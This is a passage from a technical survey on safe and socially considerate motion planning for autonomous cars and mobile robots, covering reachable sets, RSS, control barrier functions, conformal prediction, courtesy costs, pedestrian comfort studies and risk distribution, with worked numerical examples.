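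In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call the resulting guarantee *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow traffic rules. They found that, in critical situations recorded in city traffic, the car carried out only safe trajectories, even when its planner did not take other road users into account. Althoff reports in the Technical University of Munich's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* that the verification layer did not reduce driving performance in simulation. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to manoeuvres proposed by a language model, and its guarantee also covers only behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules.

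Another way to shrink the sets is to learn what each driver tends to do. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) draw the smallest ellipse around a driver's observed accelerations and compute reachable sets from it. When a new acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the system enlarges it. The planner makes a contingency plan in which only the cautious branch has to avoid the reachable sets. Planning takes 34 milliseconds on average.

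The proof for this method requires each driver to stay within the learned ellipse for a full planning horizon, which is four seconds in the simulations, so it doesn't cover a calm driver's first sudden swerve. Yang and colleagues note that engineers can include worst-case accelerations from the start, but because the ellipse never shrinks, this would lose most of the efficiency gain.

### Road users that the sensors cannot see

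Reachable sets can also cover hidden people and vehicles that may not be there. The planner places an imaginary road user at the edge of each hidden area and computes where they could go. At a blind junction, for example, the ego car may see 20 metres into the side street. A hidden car travelling at 14 metres per second could cover that distance in 1.4 seconds. If the ego car needs two seconds to clear the junction, it has to creep forward until it can see at least 28 metres.

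The harder the ego car is allowed to brake, the faster it can safely approach a place where someone may be hidden. Suppose a parked van ten metres ahead could hide a pedestrian, and the ego car needs half a second to react. If it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it can approach at 8.4 metres per second (30 km/h) and still stop before the van. If it is limited to a comfortable 2 metres per second squared, it can approach at only 5.4 metres per second (19 km/h). *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the same trade-off. Gentler fail-safe trajectories take longer, so the planner has to look further ahead, the sets become larger, and the car is more likely to seem too cautious to passengers and other road users.

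A planner could instead estimate how likely it is that someone is hidden behind a van, which would let it drive faster past most vans. However, it could not guarantee that it would avoid a person who stepped out.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed fixed rules that don't require a forecast of what each driver will do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* calls their model *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS. They note that no car can rule out every accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the automated car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

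The best-known part of RSS is the minimum distance to the car in front:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+ .$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the front car brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ while the rear car is still accelerating at $a_{\text{acc}}$. After its response time, the rear car brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

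Suppose both cars are travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the three rates are 3, 6 and 8 metres per second squared, in the order $a_{\text{acc}}$, $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. Then

$$d_{\min} = 7 + 0.4 + 20.0 - 12.25 \approx 15.1 \text{ metres}.$$

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the one in front. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that RSS is more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive.

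To calculate this distance, RSS assumes that the front car won't reverse or brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 instead of 8, it stops 2.5 metres sooner and the gap may be too short. Raising the limit makes the assumption safer but lengthens the required gap. With no limit, the required distance is 27.4 metres, because the rear car must treat the front car as already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that having no limit would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and that regulators should set the values.

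Other RSS rules cover reckless cut-ins, poor visibility and right of way. Because right of way is "given, not taken", the ego car in the merge must not insist on going first if the human driver fails to yield.

The engineering association IEEE has since published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022. According to IEEE's working group on behavioural safety, it lists the minimum set of reasonably foreseeable behaviours that developers must consider in given scenarios. RSS goes further and specifies how the car must respond. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) adds guidance on choosing and validating the values, and IEEE has approved a 2025 amendment to the standard. The standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. It excludes prediction and perception errors, so a developer can follow it and still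 have a car that measures the gap wrongly.

### A filter between the planner and the motors

A *control barrier function* turns a safety condition into a limit on the robot's next action. It assigns every state $x$ a number $h(x)$ that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. At each time step, the controller must satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\, h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

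The robot may use up at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its remaining margin in one step. If it starts in a safe state and always satisfies the inequality, $h$ never becomes negative. A safety filter applies this rule by replacing the planner's action with the closest one that satisfies the inequality.

For example, a robot drives straight towards a person who is standing still, and has to stay half a metre away. Let $h$ be the distance to the person minus 0.5 metres, with time steps of 0.1 seconds and $\gamma = 0.1$. Driving at speed $u$ reduces $h$ by $0.1u$, so the inequality becomes

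$$h - 0.1u \ge 0.9h, \quad \text{or} \quad u \le h.$$

At a distance of 2.5 metres, the speed limit is 2 m/s, so the filter leaves a planned speed of 1.2 m/s unchanged. At 1.2 metres, it cuts the speed to 0.7 m/s, and the robot keeps slowing as it approaches. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the robot would keep its planned speed until it was 0.74 metres away, which is permitted but might alarm the person.

If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the limit becomes $u \le h - 1$, and at 1.2 metres the robot has to back away at 0.3 metres per second. But if the forecast wrongly predicts that the person will stand still, the filter allows the robot to move forwards at 0.7 metres per second. The guarantee therefore depends on the forecast and on the robot being able to keep to the limit. A car can't change its speed at once, so its braking distance must also be subtracted from $h$, and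 a robot with a wall behind it may have no permitted action left.

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) measure the distance to each agent's predicted position. They subtract a further radius $r$, large enough to cover most prediction errors, from $h$.

### Choosing the margin from past errors

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing such a radius. It works with any predictor and needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. With 99 recorded encounters and an allowance of 10 percent for misses, it goes as follows:

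1. Engineers fix the predictor and collect 99 encounters that it was not trained on.
2. For each encounter, they record the largest distance between the predicted and real positions at any time step.
3. They sort the 99 errors and calculate the rank $k = \lceil (99+1)(1-0.10) \rceil = 90$.
4. They use the 90th smallest error as the radius. If it is 0.8 metres, the planner stays 0.8 metres further from every predicted position than it otherwise would.

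If the next encounter is *exchangeable* with the 99 calibration encounters, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error.

The guarantee covers the person's whole predicted path, but it holds only on average across encounters. If running children make up 5 percent of encounters, the predictor could miss every one of them and still meet the 90 percent target. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 99 errors, the true coverage rate typically differs from 90 percent by about three points. A miss may not lead to a collision, since the person may have moved away from the robot.

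A 10 percent miss rate is high for a robot that meets hundreds of people a day. Allowing only 1 percent would make the margin equal to the largest of the 99 errors. For any lower rate, the formula gives an infinite margin until engineers collect more data.

### When the margin changes people's behaviour

Changing a robot's safety margin changes how it drives, and people respond differently. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car. Recordings of those crossings are not exchangeable with encounters in which the car accelerates. If engineers update the margin using new recordings, the driving changes again and those recordings also become out of date.

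*Adaptive* conformal prediction adjusts the margin during use. For example, the robot could widen it by 9 centimetres after each miss and narrow it by 1 centimetre after each success. About one forecast in ten then misses in the long run, even if people's behaviour changes. But this guarantee is only an average over time, so the misses could all happen during one difficult minute.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, instead repeat the calibration. Simulated agents drive with the current margin, engineers recalibrate on the new recordings, and a smoothing step keeps the margin from jumping. The process stops when the margin barely changes. In one version, the researchers also retrain the predictor each time. They compared the results with no margin and with a single calibration, where success means reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision:

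| Agents | Calibration | Collisions | Forecast misses | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| 2 | Once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Repeated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Repeated, with retraining | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| 3 | None | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| 3 | Once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Repeated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Repeated, with retraining | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

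The allowed miss rate was 15 percent with two agents and 10 percent with three. Calibrating only once made the margin far too wide with two agents, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too narrow with three agents that all kept conformal margins. So engineers can't correct for agents' reactions by adding a standard extra distance.

The proof that the process settles requires people to react weakly enough that each change in the margin causes a smaller one in the next round. In the three-agent test without retraining, the margins began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

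Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want every round to be safe, including those before the margin settles. They assume a known limit on how much people's paths can change when the robot's plan changes. From this they derive a number $\kappa$, the largest change in people's paths, in metres, for each metre of change in the radius. If $r$ is the current radius and $q$ the one calculated from new recordings, the next radius must satisfy

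$$r_{\text{next}} \ge q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{next}} - r|.$$

When $q$ is smaller than $r$, the smallest solution is $(q + \kappa r)/(1+\kappa)$. With $r = 2$ metres, $q = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the robot reduces its radius to 1.2 metres instead of going straight to 0.8. The extra 0.4 metres covers the change in behaviour that the smaller radius might cause.

In the simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the radius settled at about 0.78 metres, and the pedestrian stayed within it at the guaranteed rate of 90 percent. Recalibrating without the extra term made the rate fall almost to zero in the early rounds. A radius of 0.54 metres, calculated from recordings without interaction, also failed almost every time.

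In a second simulation, with six quadcopters, the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre without any collisions. The simpler methods had no collisions either, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid every other quadcopter. The proof that the radius settles requires $\kappa$ to be below one third, but this simulation used $\kappa = 0.6$, so the proof does not cover it.

Nobody knows the true limit on how strongly real people react. Engineers can estimate it from data, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate. Each round of the car test also used 1,000 runs of the same plan, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a street. *When Environments Shift* (2026) studies a different kind of change, in the surroundings, and combines robust conformal prediction with generative models.

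### Losing confidence in a forecast

A conformal margin is the same for someone walking steadily to a door and someone wandering about. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, widen the forecast only for a person who stops behaving as expected. Their model of a walking person is

$$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}},$$

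where $Q(x,u)$ is higher for actions $u$ that bring the person closer to their presumed goal. Other researchers read $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, because a person who seems irrational may simply be avoiding a spill that the robot can't see. After each step the person takes, the robot updates its belief about $\beta$ using Bayes' rule:

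$$b_{t+1}(\beta) \propto P(u_t \mid x_t; \beta)\, b_t(\beta).$$

Suppose a person can step towards the goal, sideways or away from it, with $Q$ equal to 0, −1 and −2 respectively. The robot considers two values, $\beta = 3$, which makes a step towards the goal 95 percent likely, and $\beta = 0$, which makes all three steps equally likely. Its belief in $\beta = 3$ starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.56 after one sideways step and 0.15 after two. Over those two steps, the predicted chance that the next step is towards the goal drops from 89 to 43 percent, so the forecast spreads out and the robot keeps further away.

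The robot plans a path whose total collision probability under this model is below 1 percent. Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a quadcopter flying around a walking person. They assume that the person doesn't react to the robot, so the plan doesn't rely on the person's cooperation. However, the method responds only after the person moves unexpectedly, so it helps little with someone who behaves normally until the last half metre.

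Early versions were also slow, because they calculated the probability of every position on a grid. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates many possible walkers in parallel on a graphics processor. Each walker moves according to a goal and a confidence level drawn from the robot's current probability estimates. This produces 125 forecasts a second, about 300 times as many as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor, so a person walking at 1.3 metres per second moves only about a centimetre between updates.

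Earlier demonstrations used slow robots and at most two people, while this robot moved safely among several. Its route planner heavily penalises positions where the collision probability at that moment is 10 percent or more. The forecasts are faster, but this threshold is much looser than Fisac and colleagues' 1 percent for a whole path.

The same idea works with a learned predictor. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) starts from *Trajectron++* forecasts of a human-driven car. When the forecasts fit the car's motion, the planner avoids only the positions consistent with them. If the fit is poor, the planner allows for a wider range of steering and acceleration, and the area it avoids grows towards the full reachable set.

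### Searching for the most harmful small error

Random noise shows how a predictor copes with ordinary tracking errors. An adversarial test looks for the worst error of a given size. Starting from a recorded track $X$ with real future $Y$, the tester searches for a change $\delta$ that maximises the error of the predictor $f$:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \lVert f(X+\delta) - Y \rVert.$$

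Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed at any one position. A real car should still be able to follow the altered track, since a tracker might otherwise reject it.

For the simple predictor at the start of this section, the worst case is easy to find. If the last two positions are each 10 centimetres off in opposite directions, the speed is wrong by 2 metres per second and the forecast four seconds ahead is wrong by 8.1 metres. A predictor that calculates speed over a full second would be wrong by only 0.9 metres, but it would take longer to detect real changes, such as a car starting to brake. A neural network has no such simple formula, so the tester has to search for the worst case by computer.

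Conformal prediction can account for these errors. If a change of size $\varepsilon$ can increase the prediction error by at most $M$, engineers add $M$ to the radius. $M$ would be 8.1 metres for one of the two simple predictors and 0.9 metres for the other, so a predictor that is very sensitive to its input may need a margin too large to be useful. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues adapted this technique to cover people's reactions.

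### Assumptions, guarantees and lost time

| Method | What has to be true | What it guarantees | Cost in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | Others stay within the assumed physical limits and traffic rules | No collision during the checked period | Very high over long periods, much lower with short fail-safe plans |
| RSS | Others behave within set limits, such as maximum braking | The car does not cause a collision | Longer gaps when the limits are cautious |
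| Control barrier function | The forecast is right and the robot can brake or turn in time | The robot stays outside the minimum distance | Slower movement near people |
| Conformal prediction | New encounters resemble the calibration data | A chosen share of forecasts stays within the margin | The same extra distance from everyone |
| Confidence-aware prediction | The model describes the person at some level of confidence | Collision probability below a limit, according to the model | Small until someone behaves unexpectedly |

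In Binny and Dixit's two-agent test, successful runs took an average of 6.1 seconds without a safety margin. A poorly chosen margin, calibrated only once, raised the average to 7.6 seconds (25 percent longer), while a better one, set through repeated calibration and retraining, raised it to 6.8 seconds (12 percent longer). But only 57 percent of the runs without a margin succeeded, and the successful ones were probably easier.

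Designers can combine the methods, as Yang and colleagues do with reachable sets and barrier functions. But all five methods start from a list of detected road users. The planner can assume there are road users in areas hidden from the sensors, but if the sensors fail to detect a pedestrian in plain view, it keeps no margin around that person.

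## Accounting for the comfort and interests of others

A robot can keep its safety margin and still frighten the person it passes. If it comes down a corridor at twice walking pace and swerves at the last moment, the person may well avoid it next time. Robotics researchers distinguish *objective safety*, the absence of physical danger, from *subjective safety*, the feeling of being safe. People also have interests besides comfort. A driver who brakes for the ego car loses time, and a cyclist faces extra risk when a car squeezes past.

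A planner accounts for these effects only if its objective includes them. The game-playing car described earlier cut in front of people because its reward left out their inconvenience. Designers can change this by giving weight to other people's rewards, or by penalising the ego agent for being close to others or for making them worse off.

### Penalties for coming close

A *personal-space cost* rises as the robot approaches a person. A simple version is

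$$c(d) = A\,e^{-d/\beta},$$

where $d$ is the distance, $A$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\beta$ how quickly it fades. With illustrative values of $A = 4$ and $\beta = 0.5$ metres, passing someone at half a metre costs 1.47, at one metre 0.54 and at one and a half metres 0.20. If each extra half metre of clearance costs the robot 0.5 in lost time, it will move out to one metre but no further.

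The cost can be higher on one side of a person than on the other, so that the robot passes on the side that is customary locally. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier planner that does this.

Many designers use distances from the anthropologist Edward Hall's 1963 description of the space people keep from each other. His closest zone ends at 0.45 metres. But Hall studied how people interact with other people, and there is no strong reason to expect the same distances for a machine driving past. A cost function based only on distance also assigns the same penalty to a robot passing at one metre whether it is moving slowly or quickly.

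### Weighting the other driver's reward

*Social value orientation* is a measure from psychology of how someone divides rewards between themselves and another person. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle $\varphi$ and give each driver the utility

$$g = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}.$$

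An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and ignores the other's reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, weights their own reward and the other's equally, and an altruistic driver, at 90°, considers only the other's. A competitive driver, at −45°, tries to do better than the other.

The rewards invented earlier for the merge show what the angle does. If the human driver makes room, the driver gets −1 and the ego car 0. If the driver goes first, the driver gets 0 and the ego car −2. Suppose the ego car will go if there is room and wait otherwise, so the choice is the driver's:

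| Driver's angle | Utility of yielding | Utility of going first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1 | 0 | Goes first |
| 45° | 0.71 × (−1) + 0.71 × 0 = −0.71 | 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × (−2) = −1.41 | Yields |

The driver's choice changes at about 27°. If the ego car chooses instead, it prefers to go first at 0° and still does at 45°, because waiting would be twice as bad for it as braking would be for the driver. It would give way only above 63°. A prosocial car therefore goes first when that is better for the two of them together.

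Schwarting and colleagues use the angle mainly for prediction. Their system computes the path a driver would take at each candidate angle and favours the angles whose paths are closest to the driver's actual path. It then looks for an equilibrium between all the cars' plans, so no car has to be the leader.

On 92 recorded merges on a Los Angeles motorway, this reduced the squared position error by 25 percent (about 13 percent in terms of distance) compared with a model that treats other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes. Most of the reduction came from the angles, since the same game with purely egoistic drivers reduced the squared error by only 5 percent.

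The estimated angle can change within a single interaction, however, so it is not a stable trait. In one merge, the driver in the target lane first looked egoistic, then prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, then egoistic again once the other car was in. The angle may indicate little more than whether the driver is currently making room. Like any estimate made from tracks alone, it also can't distinguish courtesy from self-protection.

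Designers can freely choose the ego car's own angle. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial setting may be desirable, but also that the car could become more competitive when merging, because people do. In their data, merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. A car that imitates this is easier for others to predict but less considerate.

### Charging for inconvenience

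Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, start from the idea that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Their planner minimises

$$C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\left\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\right\},$$

where $C_H$ is the human driver's cost under the ego car's plan, $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is what that cost would have been in some alternative situation, and $\lambda$ sets how much courtesy counts. The car pays for making the driver worse off than in the alternative, and earns nothing for making the driver better off. Sun and colleagues consider three alternatives:

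- The ego car is not on the road at all.
- The ego car does whatever would help the driver most.
- The ego car keeps doing what it was doing.

In the merge, pulling ahead costs the driver 1 and the ego car nothing, while holding back costs the ego car 2. If the ego car were absent or fully helpful, the driver's cost would be 0, so pulling ahead carries a courtesy cost of $\lambda$ and the ego car gives way when $\lambda$ exceeds 2. But if the ego car had held its speed, the driver would have had to brake anyway. Pulling ahead then makes the driver no worse off, and the ego car goes first however large $\lambda$ is. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues in which a human was turning right in front of the ego car, the car likewise went first under the "keeps doing what it was doing" alternative and slowed down under the other two.

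When the alternative is the fully helpful case, the courtesy formula is equivalent to social value orientation. The driver can never do better than in that case, so the maximum with zero never takes effect, and subtracting a fixed number doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost. This leaves the driver's cost multiplied by $\lambda$, which equals the tangent of the social value orientation angle. A weight of 2 corresponds to the 63° found above. The courtesy formula differs from social value orientation only when the driver could end up better off than in the alternative.

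In simulated lane changes, a higher $\lambda$ made the car leave a larger gap in front of the human driver, or merge behind if the human was driving faster. Sun and colleagues also looked for courtesy in real driving. They learned cost functions with and without the courtesy term from 100 lane changes on a Californian motorway, and tested them on 53 others. The cost functions with the courtesy term produced paths that were closer to the human ones and left more room for the following driver.

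Learning $\lambda$ from people makes a car as courteous as the average driver, which may not be what anyone wants. Being courteous to one person can also inconvenience another. In one simulation, the car needed to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction. With a high $\lambda$, it backed up to block the car behind it so that an oncoming human driver could get through undisturbed. The formula included only that driver, and Sun and colleagues leave open how to be courteous to many people at once.

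### What pedestrians report

The direct way to put numbers on all these costs is to ask people how an encounter felt. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers walk towards a robot in a corridor 3.2 metres wide. The robot moved at 1.4 metres per second for half of them and 2.8 for the other half. An operator steered it by remote control, but the volunteers believed it was driving itself. After each pass they rated their comfort from 1 to 5.

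One of the recorded variables was the *projected time-to-collision*, which is the distance between robot and person divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking:

$$t_c = \frac{\lVert \vec d \rVert^2}{\vec d \cdot \vec v}.$$

Here $\vec d$ is the vector between them and $\vec v$ is the velocity at which they approach. If they pass on straight parallel lines a distance $L$ apart with a combined speed $V$, the lowest value is $2L/V$, so the measure depends on both distance and speed. With a walker at 1.4 metres per second and one metre between the lines, the minimum is 0.71 seconds for the slower robot and 0.48 seconds for the faster one.

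The researchers calculated the distance correlation between each variable and comfort. This runs from 0 to 1 and also picks up curved relationships, such as comfort that peaks at a middle value:

| Variable | Correlation with comfort | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest projected time-to-collision | 0.269 | 0.002 |
| Smallest distance | 0.219 | below 0.011 |
| Robot speed | 0.214 | below 0.001 |
| Distance at the lowest time-to-collision | 0.196 | 0.033 |
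| Sideways distance when passing | 0.167 | 0.132 |
| Sharpest curve in the robot's path | 0.107 | 0.732 |

These relationships are weak. The last row shows that a value of 0.1 can easily arise by chance in a sample of this size, and even the strongest result is not far above that level. The average rating was 4.04 for the slower robot and 3.56 for the faster one. Comfort rose steeply with distance at around half a metre and then levelled off, which suggests that a personal-space penalty should fall steeply over the same range and then level off.

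Jafari and colleagues combined all six variables into a score that labels each encounter comfortable or not. The odds that a person was comfortable were 3.67 times higher when the score labeled the encounter comfortable. However, it labeled 96 of 145 encounters correctly, only one more than if it had labeled every encounter comfortable. The researchers also chose the score's weights using the same data they tested it on. The score may help a planner rank paths, but it can't yet be used to tell whether a particular person is at ease.

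### Why a remote-controlled robot felt better

The same group compared two automatic controllers in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026). Both steer the robot with social forces, but the repulsion from a person depends on distance in one and on projected time-to-collision in the other. The 477 usable trials also include remote-controlled passes. The number of volunteers, their ages and their trust ratings exactly match those in the first study, so the two studies probably share people and remote-controlled trials and are not independent evidence.

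| Robot | Lowest time-to-collision (s) | Smallest distance (m) | Median comfort | Median smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based forces | 0.58 | 0.73 | 3 | 4 |
| Time-based forces | 1.01 | 0.99 | 4 | 4 |
| Remote control, 1.4 m/s | 0.71 | 0.95 | 4 | 5 |
| Remote control, 2.8 m/s | 0.53 | 1.02 | 4 | 5 |

People clearly preferred the time-based controller to the distance-based one, but it also drove more slowly near them, so the timing rule may not fully explain the preference. A remote-controlled robot moving at 1.4 metres per second left people less time than the time-based controller did and about the same distance, yet they rated it slightly more comfortable (p = 0.05). Jafari and colleagues think smoothness explains this, because volunteers rated both remote-controlled versions as clearly smoother. The operators could steer but not change speed, so their robots never slowed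 down or hesitated, and people may have liked that steadiness.

*Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026), a third experiment from the group, gives some support to this. It added a forecast to both controllers by averaging the social force over the next two seconds, assuming everyone would keep their current velocity. Ten young men from a mechanical engineering department made 200 passes. The forecast made no significant difference to any of their ratings, though with ten people the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The time-based controllers kept a longer time-to-collision than the distance-based ones, but they nearly stopped just before reaching the person. Some participants mistook this precaution for uncertainty and reported more discomfort.

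The volunteers in these studies were mostly young men with a high opinion of robots, and each was alone in a corridor with one robot. The results provide little evidence about older people, crowds, or people who already fear robots.

### Moving aside early

If late or hesitant reactions cause discomfort, a robot might do better to react long before it has to. Shiba and colleagues tested this with a parcel robot for apartment buildings in Japan. In a pilot with ten people, moving aside at six metres felt uncomfortably close and at ten metres confused some of them, so the team settled on eight. When the robot detects someone within that distance, its route planner adds the cost

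$$c = 0.5 - 0.5\,\vec v \cdot \hat d,$$

where $\vec v$ points along the left-hand lane and $\hat d$ is the direction of the next step. A step along the lane costs nothing, a step straight across it 0.5 and a step against it 1, so the robot drifts to the left and stays there.

Forty-two company employees then encountered the robot in a mock-up corridor 1.6 metres wide. When they met it head-on, they rated the early lane change safer and smoother than driving on at constant speed, slowing down or stopping 1.2 metres away. They also rated the lane change more polite than driving on or slowing down, though not clearly more polite than stopping. The lane change didn't get them to the end of the corridor any faster. In interviews, several said they felt secure once they could tell the robot had detected them.

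Some of the preference may reflect extra room, because the robot ran 0.45 metres from the wall after changing lanes but 0.65 metres from it in the other three versions. At blind corners, where neither side could see the other in time, no behaviour was clearly best. Some people wanted a visible reaction, and others preferred the robot to carry on and let them step around it.

### Motion that gives away the plan

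An early lane change also shows the person which side the robot will pass on. Researchers call motion *legible* if an observer can infer the goal from the start of the movement. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) studies a related case, in which the observer already knows the goal but not how the robot will reach it. The paper defines a plan as *t-predictable* if an observer can infer the rest from its first $t$ actions.

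They assume that observers expect cheap plans more than expensive ones. The probability of guessing the rest of the plan is then

$$P(a_{t+1},\ldots,a_T \mid S, G, a_1,\ldots,a_t) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(a_{t+1},\ldots,a_T)}}{\sum_{\tilde a} e^{-\beta c(\tilde a_{t+1},\ldots,\tilde a_T)}},$$

where $S$ is the starting state, $G$ the goal, $c$ the cost of the remaining actions, and the sum covers every way of finishing the task. Suppose a robot has made its first delivery, two routes for the others remain, and $\beta$ is 1. If they cost 10 and 10.5, an observer guesses the cheaper one with a probability of 62 percent. If a different first delivery leaves routes that cost 10 and 14, the figure is 98 percent. A *t*-predictable planner will make that first delivery even if the whole trip becomes somewhat longer.

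In an online experiment, 200 people watched robots visit none, one or two of five or six targets, then guessed the order of the remaining targets. The model's predicted success rates correlated with people's actual success rates at 0.87. People who had seen one target visited guessed best when the planner had optimised for guesses made after one target. For people who had seen two, optimising for guesses after two targets was not clearly better than optimising for guesses after one, and the odd opening moves it produced annoyed them.

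Fourteen other people then worked alongside a real robot and had to reach some of its targets before it did. They succeeded more often with the predictable robot than with one that took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred the predictable one.

Visiting targets is very different from passing a stranger on a pavement, but Fisac and colleagues extend the idea to paths. Their robot would choose the narrower of two passages, because once it is inside, there is only one likely way for it to continue.

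This can conflict with the contingency planning described earlier, which keeps two plans identical for as long as possible. In the merge, the ego car might hold its speed for a second to see whether the other driver yields. During that second, the driver gets no sign of what the car will do. Slowing down at once would make the car's intention clear, but it would lose the chance to go first.

### Who carries the risk

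Driving also spreads small amounts of risk between people, even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the ego car is overtaking a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. The further it moves over, the safer the cyclist and the greater the danger to its own passenger. With invented risks, each the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity:

| Gap to the cyclist | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Higher of the two |
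|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 1.2 m | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 1.5 m | 4.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 4.5 |

A car that protects only its passenger leaves the cyclist 0.8 metres, one that minimises total risk leaves 1.2 metres, and one that protects whoever is worst off leaves 1.5 metres. A rule that only equalises the two risks also gives 1.5 metres here, but it would equally allow a plan that endangered the passenger more without helping the cyclist. Waiting behind the cyclist would lower both risks but delay the car, so the choice always involves travel time as well as fairness.

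*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that risk in motion planning usually means potential harm to the automated vehicle, and proposes a planner that can instead minimise risk from any road user's point of view. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) aim to distribute risk fairly among all road users, in line with recommendations from a European Commission expert group. Any such planner depends on its forecasts. If the predictor underestimates how often cyclists swerve, the planner will distribute risk based on inaccurate estimates.

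Passengers may demand less protection than manufacturers fear. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative German survey in which respondents chose the car's manoeuvre in traffic situations. They were willing to take some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. However, their choices on a screen exposed them to no real danger, and buyers might decide differently about their own car.

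### People the system sees less well

A fair rule doesn't help someone the car hasn't detected. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) found that all 24 of the top methods on a leading benchmark missed children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight newer detectors and found that they also missed children more often in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset, with an average difference in miss rate of 20 percent. Both studies are some years old, and neither tested a complete car's combined cameras, lidar and radar.

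They also measure detection rather than prediction. The two are connected, because when a child is detected late, the prediction has to be made from a shorter record of the child's movement. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of trajectory prediction errors for children and adults, or for wheelchair users and people on foot.

Prediction errors probably differ between groups of people. A model trained mostly on walking adults may predict sidesteps that a wheelchair can't make, and may fail to anticipate children's sudden changes of direction. The usual scores would hardly show the difference, because they average over everyone. If 2 percent of tracks belong to children, and the error is 1 metre for them and 0.4 metres for everyone else, the overall average is 0.412 metres. Reporting errors separately for each group would reveal the gap, provided that the dataset labels the groups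 and contains enough people from each.

### Taking advantage of a cautious machine

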